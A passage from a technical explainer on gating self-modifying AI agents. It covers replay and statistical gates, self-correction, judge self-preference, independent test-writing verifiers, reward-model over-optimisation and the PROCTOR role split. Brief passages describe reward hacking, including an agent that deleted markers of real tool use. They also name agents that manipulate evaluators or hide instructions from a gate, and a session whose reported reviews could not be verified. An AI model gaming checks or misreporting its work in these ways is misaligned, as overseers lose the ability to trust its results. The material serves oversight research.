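| Failed: second timeout | Task completion | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Protected: agent found a payment fault | Task completion | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Protected: agent corrected a date format | Tool correctness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Rule A improves the first failed case by 0.30, and its largest loss is 0.02, so the harness accepts it. Rule B improves the same case by 0.40 but lowers a protected case by 0.60, so the harness rejects it. A gate that scored only the failed cases would have ranked rule B higher.

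When an environment cannot replay a past session, or a replay is inconclusive, the harness uses a forward trial, in which the rule stays in force for the next three sessions. The rule passes if the original failure disappears or its rate falls by at least 0.05. This trial has no protected cases and no isolation, because the unproven rule already applies to real tasks.

The forward trial can also be very easy to pass. If the harness has no earlier sessions for comparison, it uses a baseline failure rate of 100 per cent. A rule then passes even if the failure occurs in two of the next three sessions, since two-thirds is well below 100 per cent. Suppose the failure occurs in half of all sessions and the rule has no effect. The rule still has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.5³), because only one of the three sessions has to avoid the failure.

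The harness also checks for rules that are sound individually but conflict with one another. It replays the stored cases with all active rules in place and reports a failure if any metric on any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. This check may also be the only protection against a bad deletion, because the agent's tools let it retire rules as well as add them, and the admission test covers only additions.

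### What the harness achieved

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 paired comparisons of an agent with and without the harness. They used two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5) on four sets of tasks. The sets were AppWorld (long tasks in simulated apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two from τ²-bench (customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop). Each agent attempted each task four times.

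The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness accepted 1,244 of them. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. Of these, 211 (55 per cent) had improved results on the failure they were meant to fix but damaged something that had worked before, so a gate that tested only the target failure would have accepted them.

The true number of harmful rules could be higher, because two protected cases are a small sample. If a rule damages one in ten past successes, two cases chosen at random will reveal it only 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²). The number could also be lower, because agents perform differently from run to run and the researchers did not repeat replays to see whether the verdicts would change. Five cases with four metrics each give 20 chances of a false alarm. If each score had an independent 2 per cent chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject about a third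 of harmless rules (1 − 0.98²⁰).

The average task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. Only two gains were statistically clear. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 on the shop tasks. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the pairs share tasks and models, so they are not 16 independent results.

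These gains do not show that the gate itself helped. The ordinary agent wrote no rules, so the benefit could have come from the failure notices or from having rules of any kind. Tayebati and colleagues describe, but did not run, the comparison that would settle this, in which an agent adopts its own rules immediately and everything else stays the same.

On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the agents proposed 70 rules and the harness accepted every one. Many replays on the airline tasks stopped too early because the harness counted turns incorrectly. Both statistically clear gains came from runs that relied mostly on replay, but those runs also had more tasks, which makes a small gain easier to detect.

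Accepted rules can also do harm as they accumulate. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness's advantage fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate, and the guard could not have caught the decline because it only detects drops of at least 0.05 on a stored case. This loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. The rules may have conflicted or filled the context window with distracting text.

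The harness raised total cost to 1.72 times that of the ordinary agent and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times slower. It also assumes that the agent is not working against the gate. It has no defence against an agent that stores instructions elsewhere, manipulates the evaluator, or writes a rule whose harm the metrics can't detect.

### How much improvement is enough?

The harness applies the same margin of 0.05 to gains and losses, although an agent usually succeeds more often than it fails. Suppose the invoicing agent fails on 20 per cent of its tasks. A new rule could raise the score on each of those tasks by 0.05 and lower it on each of the others by just under 0.05. The gate would accept the rule, but the average score would fall by about 0.03 (0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05).

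Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how large the gain must be to outweigh the possible losses. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. L is the average change in score on the tasks it fails, multiplied by Z. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks where it succeeds. If an agent sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds at a task, the task counts towards both groups in proportion. A modification is "qualified" if

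L ≥ λ and D ≤ δ,

where λ is the smallest acceptable contribution from failed tasks and δ is the largest acceptable change on successful ones. The main result is that every qualified modification changes the overall average score by at least

λ − (1 − Z)δ.

In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss. Those tasks make up a share 1 − Z of the total, so they can lower the average by at most (1 − Z)δ. If λ is larger than that, the modification must improve the agent overall.

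Suppose the invoicing agent's new rule raises the score on failed tasks by 0.30 on average. With Z = 0.2, L is 0.06. If D is at most 0.05, the loss is at most 0.04 and the agent gains at least 0.02. If D could be as high as 0.10, the loss could reach 0.08, and the formula would no longer guarantee a gain.

A real regulator has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a "Two-Gate" rule, which requires the estimated L to reach a threshold τ and the estimated D to stay within δ. It also requires a positive margin after allowing for errors in L, D and Z:

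τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Here Z is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the largest expected error in one of the estimates. If τ is 0.06, δ is 0.05, the errors in L and D are 0.01 and the error in Z is 0.02, the guaranteed gain shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0008. Estimating a 20 per cent failure rate that precisely, to within 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,500 tasks.

When the errors stay within these limits, the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up, even if each proposal depends on earlier ones. The regulator must collect new reference data after each accepted change, because the modified agent will fail on different tasks.

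The rule stops approving changes once an agent's average score is high enough. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, a δ of 0.05 and a combined estimation error of 0.02, it can approve nothing once the score reaches 0.935 (1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02). Any further improvement would be too small to cover the losses the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues offer an alternative that subtracts the losses measured for the particular candidate, so it can approve a harmless improvement above that level. It still needs more test runs as the room for improvement shrinks.

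An experiment on data-science programming tasks from the DS-1000 benchmark illustrated the problem. Three methods of generating changes produced 288 outputs, and only two passed validation. Later tests on separate tasks suggested, with wide uncertainty, that between 26 and 39 per cent of each method's outputs had met the target. One rejected change had an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038. The experiment did not test the guarantee of overall improvement. Its target allowed a D of 0.50, which would guarantee a gain only for an agent that failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

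### Why repeated testing needs a correction

A producer that keeps proposing changes has many chances to pass a test by luck. If each useless proposal has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about five out of 100 will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99 per cent. The producer may then build on those changes.

Repeatedly checking one proposal's results has a similar effect. Suppose the regulator runs its tasks in ten equal batches. After each batch, it applies an ordinary 5 per cent test to all the results so far, and it stops as soon as the old and new versions appear to differ. If the change has no effect, the regulator still has about a 19 per cent chance of finding a difference, because an ordinary test is designed for a number of tasks fixed in advance.

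*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* uses tests that remain valid whenever the regulator chooses to stop. Instead of an ordinary confidence interval, it calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average difference between two versions after n tasks is accurate to within

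(1/n) √[(ρ + n)(2 ln(2/α) + ln((ρ + n)/ρ))],

where α is the permitted chance of error and ρ is a constant that sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With 100 tasks, α = 0.05 and ρ = 10, this gives a margin of 0.33. A comparable interval that allows only one look has a margin of 0.27.

To correct for the number of proposals, SEA divides a total error allowance δ₀ among all the tests it will ever run. The k-th confirmation test receives

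δ_k = δ₀ / (Z k ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39.

This Z is a constant, unrelated to the failure rate, that makes the infinite series of allowances add up to exactly δ₀. If Z were 2, the allowances would add up to about 1.69 times δ₀. With δ₀ at 5 per cent, the allowance is 3.1 per cent for the first test, 0.6 per cent for the second and 0.03 per cent for the tenth. If each test is valid, the chance of any false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, however many changes the agent proposes.

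Later proposals therefore need stronger evidence. In the example with 100 tasks, the margin grows from 0.34 for the first proposal to 0.47 for the tenth. A regulator can reduce the margin by running more tasks, but that takes time and money.

SEA's gate runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks with matching random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the difference in score. It then subtracts a penalty for how far the change shifted the distribution of scores, because a modified agent may later face different situations. It accepts the change if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so a change can pass without a proven improvement. Otherwise, the gate returns "no solution found" and keeps the old version.

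The statistical methods are well established, but no one has proven that their guarantees hold in this setting. The agent chooses each proposal after seeing earlier results, and the size of the penalty depends on a constant the designers must assume.

In a trial with GPT-5.5 on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the gate accepted no changes. That run still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 for a control run in the same configuration. The difference of seven was luck, but a gate that compared only the two totals would have counted it as an improvement. The difference is also larger than the five-task gain that the paper attributes to SEA as a whole, which also rests on single runs. The full system ran with this gate switched off because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the other scheduled components combined.

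## Does a separate checker catch more than self-checking?

A separate checker needs extra model runs, so it is worth having only if it catches faults that the producer would miss in its own work. In experiments so far, checkers that ran and tested the work found faults that the producer had missed, while checkers that only reread it did little better than the producer.

### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

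*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of its time did not improve their answers when asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback. In every case it describes where correction worked, the model received new information. Models repaired code better after seeing what happened when it ran, and corrected answers better when they could use a search engine or a calculator.

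This left open why self-correction failed. A model may not know that an answer is wrong, or it may have the knowledge but fail to apply it to its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguished the two explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error appeared in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other it appeared in the user's message. A model that corrected the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge it needed. Tsui's measure is

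Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 per cent.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open-source models that had no training in extended reasoning. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faults in long mathematical solutions. Two commercial models, both now old, had smaller blind spots of 52.5 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4). Tsui traces the weakness to training data. The example conversations used to train ordinary models contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while text from reasoning models contains many. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced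 the blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent without any training.

A regulator in a separate run receives the producer's work as input, where errors are easier to spot. But the 64.5 per cent figure overstates the likely benefit, because it leaves out errors that a model could not correct in either its input or its own output. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models probably didn't know enough to recognise many of the rest, and starting a new session with the same model doesn't add knowledge.

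### Does a fresh session help?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the simplest kind of separation, in which the same model reviews the work in a new session. Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of work, consisting of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

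| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

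A fresh review did better than a second review in the same session, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004, corrected for multiple comparisons). The language of the review also differed between the two conditions, which may have contributed. The fresh review also did better than a single self-review, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Giving the fresh reviewer the original request did not help and may have hurt. Every method missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors.

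The paper's first version claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song narrowed the claim after re-examining the records of one self-review run. A Claude session had transcribed the reviews into data files without keeping the original output, and 92 per cent of the descriptions from that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that the reviews were genuine, so the table leaves that run out. Including it would have made all three advantages statistically significant. The other runs have no original output either, so the records behind the corrected results can't be verified.

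### Do models favour their own work?

A regulator that runs on the producer's model might also be biased towards text like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rated their own text higher than other text that human judges considered equally good. The three models tested could distinguish their own writing from other text better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, the models' preference for it rose or fell in proportion.

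Early results of this kind were hard to interpret. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticised many early studies for testing few models, or for drawing the judges and the models being judged from the same group. When they come from the same group, each judge assesses a different set of competing models, which obscures the cause of any bias. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

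Researchers can deal with that last problem by using questions with known answers and counting only the cases in which a judge votes for its own wrong answer. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the questions a judge gets wrong are usually ones it finds hard, so it may vote for a wrong answer by guessing, whoever wrote it. They therefore also measured how often each judge voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3 per cent of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after the subtraction.

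Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, using 16 models. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and it may be greater in more capable models. On a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no self-preference, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed self-preference of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points. That trend comes from a single, older family of models.

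These results change the argument for using a different model as the judge. If most apparent self-preference comes from a judge's inability to tell good work from bad, an equally able model from another company will have much the same difficulty. A better remedy is to give the judge more evidence, such as the result of running the code.

### Anthropic's three-agent harness

The evaluator in Anthropic's harness for building applications gets evidence of this kind by clicking through the finished program in a web browser, as a user would, and checking what the program has stored in its database. Before the evaluator runs, a planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator agent builds the application. The evaluator was too lenient until Anthropic tuned it.

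The engineer who built the harness compared it with a single agent. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received the same request for a program that lets users make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the games it made did not respond to the player because a connection in the code was broken. The harness produced a program with a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much.

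This comparison can't establish how much the separate evaluator contributed, because the two systems differed in other ways. The planner had turned the request into 16 features across ten stages, far more than the single agent attempted, so part of the extra cost went toward building a larger program. The written grading criteria also helped on their own. In related web design experiments, the generator received the same criteria as the evaluator, and its first drafts were noticeably better even before the evaluator gave any feedback.

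This evidence also comes from very few runs, and the engineer knew which system had produced each result when judging it. In the design experiments, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, although the evaluator's scores generally rose from round to round. Even after several rounds of tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

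After Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The generator could now do many tasks that had previously needed a check, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead. The evaluator still found faults in harder work. In a music production program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music, since Claude cannot hear.

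Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't reliably do a task alone. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so an evaluator that was useful with Opus 4.6 may now be a waste of money on the same task.

### A controlled test with 46 faults

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, offer stronger evidence, because they registered their two main hypotheses and their method of analysis before running the experiment. They also define what independence should mean for an agent that checks software, by adapting the three forms in the engineering standard IEEE 1012:

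- Technical independence means context independence, with model independence as an option.
- Managerial independence means that the builder's control loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier.
- Incentive independence replaces the standard's financial independence. The verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success, since a verifier that earns a reward for approving releases has the same incentive as the builder.

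The experiment varied only technical independence. It used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each had ten written requirements and a set of faulty versions, 46 in all. Each faulty version contained one small change that broke a requirement but still passed a basic set of tests. Sion and April wrote the first service, and two models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the others.

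Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from its specification and wrote tests for it. A verifier, using the same model in a fresh context, then wrote more tests in two phases. In the first phase it saw the specification but not the program. In the second it could also read the program, and it received up to six altered copies whose changes its tests had missed. After five runs per service, Sion and April compared how many of the 46 faults each set of tests caught.

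Of the 46 faults, 11 were detected more often by the verifier's tests and one by the builder's, while 34 were tied. If neither side had an advantage, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6 per cent of the time (2 × 13/2¹²).

The difference came from faults in behavior that the builder implemented correctly but did not test. In the payments service, for instance, a customer who retries a payment must not pay twice, even after logging in again. The builder's program handled this correctly in every run, but its tests never covered it, so a faulty version that lost track of the payment when the customer started a new session would pass them. Across this fault and a similar one, the verifier's tests caught the fault in 6 of 10 attempts and the builder's in none.

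Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the verifier never prevented a faulty release. Its tests would be useful later, when someone changes a working program, which is the usual situation for a self-modifying agent. The invoicing company could have an independent verifier write some of its protected cases, because the producer's own tests may leave out behaviour that a later instruction could break.

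The advantage was also uneven. On the equipment service, both sets of tests found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. On the two services that models had written, all seven faults in the verifier's favour came from room bookings. The verifier also made an extra effort that the builder had no chance to make, so a fresh context may not explain the whole difference. In Song's study, a second review in the same session did not help, which suggests that extra effort alone is not enough. However, those reviewers read the work without testing it.

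### A different model, and the cost of false alarms

Sion and April also tried a verifier that saw only the specification, one that went straight to the program, and GPT-5.5, a model from another provider. In the table, a "wrong test" is one that rejects correct behaviour. The last column counts runs in which a correct program failed at least one of the verifier's tests.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Extra tokens per run | Wrong tests | Correct programs blocked |
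|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, specification only | 90.6% | 67,400 | 1.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, program and specification | 93.7% | 76,400 | 1.0% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 125,900 | 0.7% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 69,800 | 2.3% | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests. The Claude verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults, and GPT-5.5 did better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so this does not show that model independence is useless. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this job, and it used little more than half as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the Claude verifier. A fairer test would have each model verify programs built by both. If each did better on the other's programs than on its own, the benefit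 would come from the difference between the models and not from their ability.

Going straight to the program was almost as effective as using both phases and used about 60 per cent as many tokens. But a verifier that starts from the specification can also detect what the specification leaves out. Sion and April deliberately left open whether an empty payment identifier was valid. The two-phase Claude verifier flagged this omission in all five runs. The builder, the verifier that went straight to the program, and GPT-5.5 never flagged it.

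False alarms were a bigger problem than the small share of wrong tests suggests. Suppose a verifier writes 100 tests and each has a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). If one is, a gate that requires every test to pass will block a correct program.

The original results looked much worse, with the two-phase verifier blocking correct programs in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because of a defect in the researchers' test harness. The harness called every test without arguments, so any test that needed a list of inputs crashed on every program, including the reference version. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They found the defect because a builder refused to change its program and pointed out that the tests were crashing. The blocking figures in the table come from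 a recount with those tests running properly, which was not part of the registered plan. The detection figures are the registered ones, and the recount didn't change either main conclusion.

A builder's objection can expose a bad test. But a builder that can dismiss tests on its own is again approving its own work. Sion and April therefore let the builder dispute a failure but leave the release decision to a human. No builder damaged a correct program in response to a wrong test.

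### A verifier that hurt, then helped

In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) added a verifier to existing agents and measured how the agents' scores changed. The verifier had to break the agent's claim into parts, run at least one independent check where possible, and return a verdict without repairing the work.

In the paper's first version, which used GPT-5.4, the verifier lowered the score from 75.2 to 74.4 per cent on 125 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 41.7 to 33.3 per cent on 36 tasks from OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer. A revised version with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reports gains of 0.2 and 8.4 percentage points on the same two benchmarks. The reversal may not mean much, because luck could easily produce a change as large as the original OSWorld loss. That loss amounts to three tasks, and a score based on 36 tasks has a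 standard error of about 8 points.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a verifier helps when its standard of success is close to that of the final evaluation. On a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites, the verifier reran tests of the exact database query that had gone wrong, and the official tests confirmed its verdict. On a fault in SymPy, a mathematics library, the verifier reported that the agent had solved the problem, but the official test failed. The basic agent had solved that task without a verifier.

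A clear standard may help even without a second agent. In the first version, the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified, 4.8 points or six tasks, came from a retry loop in which the agent kept working until it met the task's acceptance criteria or ran out of attempts. A company with reliable tests might therefore gain more from making its producer pass them than from paying for another model to review the work.

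### When does a second process earn its cost?

A separate regulator is worthwhile when the damage it prevents costs more than running it and dealing with its false alarms. For each proposed change, this means that

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × b.

Here p is the chance that a proposal is bad, d is the extra share of bad proposals that a separate regulator catches compared with self-checking, and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. On the other side, c is the cost of running the regulator, f is the share of good proposals it wrongly blocks, and b is the loss from each wrongly blocked proposal.

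Suppose one in ten of the invoicing agent's proposals is bad, and each bad one that gets through causes $500 of damage. If a separate regulator catches an extra 10 per cent of the bad proposals, it saves an average of $5 per proposal. If it costs $2 per proposal to run and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good proposals, at $20 each in an engineer's time, its total cost is $2.90 per proposal, so it is worth having. With a better producer that makes only one bad proposal in 50, the saving falls to $1 and the cost is $2.98, so the company would do better without the regulator. Anthropic's evaluator became overhead on easier tasks for the same reason.

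Checking lasting changes makes more financial sense than checking every piece of work. An error in one invoice might cost $20, so a $2 check that rarely finds anything isn't worth the money. A bad line in the instruction file affects every invoice until someone removes it, so the same check can save many times what it costs.

The most uncertain quantity is d. It was close to zero when Song's reviewers only reread the work, and about 10 percentage points on average when Sion and April's verifier wrote tests, though one of the three services showed no gain. A company can estimate d by planting known faults in its own system and counting how many the producer and the regulator each catch. The estimate needs repeating whenever either model changes, because a stronger producer may no longer need a separate regulator.

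## What happens when the producer is optimised against the regulator?

In the controlled experiments above, the checkers judged work that nobody had tailored to them. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, proposes a change, learns whether the regulator accepted it, and proposes another. Over many rounds, this favours changes that suit the regulator. A regulator that is accurate enough for a single check can fail over many, because the search keeps finding bad proposals that the regulator misjudges.

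### When most proposals are bad

An accurate regulator can let through many bad changes even if the producer never adapts to it. Suppose the invoicing agent makes 2,000 proposals, of which 100 are good and 1,900 are bad. If the regulator accepts 95 per cent of the good proposals and 5 per cent of the bad ones, it accepts 95 of each, so half of the changes that take effect are bad.

Now suppose the producer learns what the regulator overlooks, and the false acceptance rate rises to 20 per cent. The regulator still accepts 95 good proposals, but now accepts 380 bad ones, and 80 per cent of the changes that take effect are bad. In general,

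bad share = (1 − g)a / ((1 − g)a + gt),

where g is the share of proposals that are good, t is the share of good proposals that the regulator accepts, and a is its false acceptance rate. With g at 5 per cent, keeping the bad share down to one in ten requires a false acceptance rate of about 0.56 per cent. If half of the proposals were good, the original regulator would already do better than that, with a bad share of 5 per cent. Improving the producer can therefore help as much as improving the regulator.

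If the harness allows several drafts of each proposal, the false acceptance rate can also rise through luck alone, because each draft is another chance for a bad change to pass. Repeated statistical testing needs a correction for the same reason. If the regulator explains each rejection, the producer can aim its next draft at the objection, which may or may not improve the change.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI, raising the measured score without doing better at the intended task is called reward hacking. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted the markers of real tool use is an example.

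### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against a reward model. A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train the language model to score well on these predictions, so the reward model does part of a regulator's job.

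Tracking true quality would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of humans and called its scores "gold". This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

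They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training gradually adjusts the language model's weights towards answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. These curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

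Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to 0. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they began. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score improves early, and β sets how fast further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods.

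The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many answers it takes to reach the peak. The example below uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

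| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these values, picking the answer the proxy scores highest from 22,000 gives a worse result than picking it from ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

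Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer that scores well on the proxy is then probably both good and lucky, and the expected share of its advantage that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The search wastes effort on noise, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The invoicing agent's regulator could likewise keep accepting more detailed instructions until the file leaves too little room for the task.

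Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make the peak come earlier, though the researchers tried only two sizes. They also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of replacing the proxy with a freshly trained one during reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same and the total distance d is divided into k equal stages with a new proxy for each, the formula gives an extra βd log k.

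### What later work found

The 2022 models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers considered them too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same basic pattern in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve still fitted when GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the gold score, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that an optimiser denied one known weakness can exploit others.

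How much optimisation a judge can stand also depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the cap on the KL divergence (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to any one request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

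More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38 per cent, from 3.90σ to 5.39σ. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted far worse. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of humans and selected from answers that a fixed model had already written, so the result may not carry over exactly to training.

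None of these studies involved an agent editing its own instructions. But a harness that generates many candidate instruction files and keeps the one its judge scores highest is doing best-of-n sampling, so actual quality is likely to rise and then fall there too. Nobody can calculate in advance where the peak will be. To notice that it had passed the peak, the invoicing company would need a measure of quality that the search does not use.

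### PROCTOR

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi reports on running loops of this kind over several months in 2026. The systems automatically rewrote prompts to improve their scores on commercial contracts, compliance reviews and assessments of code quality. Eleven kinds of failure in the scoring led to the design of PROCTOR, which divides the work among four roles.

| Role | What it does | What it cannot do |
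|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnoses why cases failed | Write prompt text |
| Optimizer | Drafts a small patch to the prompt | Run tests or apply the patch |
| Teacher | Grades the text of the patch against a rubric | Write or apply a patch |
| Orchestrator | Runs tests, applies patches and keeps records | Apply a patch that has failed a fixed check or that the Teacher has rejected |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and start each round with no memory of the last. They see only what the orchestrator passes them. Wahi calls the orchestrator an agent too, and it has every tool in the system, so the restrictions on it are only as strong as the code that enforces them.

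Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed patch, and S ⊕ p the prompt with the patch applied. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it and 0 otherwise. R is the share of training cases that a prompt passes. The orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if a new test run gives

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The fixed checks run before the Teacher sees a patch, and the Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. They reject a patch that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits to the instructions, though the edit limit rises to five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring. They also reject text that tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The harness must still be able to read the patched prompt, which must specify the same output format as before. A patch that fails any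 check goes back to the Optimizer. After three failed attempts, the orchestrator stops retrying and restores the last working prompt.

This order also saves money, because the fixed checks cost almost nothing. In one run on 100 cases, the whole exchange between the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million.

The last condition compares only total pass rates, so a patch that fixes one case and breaks another stays in place. The gate in the Self-Healing Harness is stricter and would reject such a patch if the harness replayed the case that broke.

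### How the scores misled the loop

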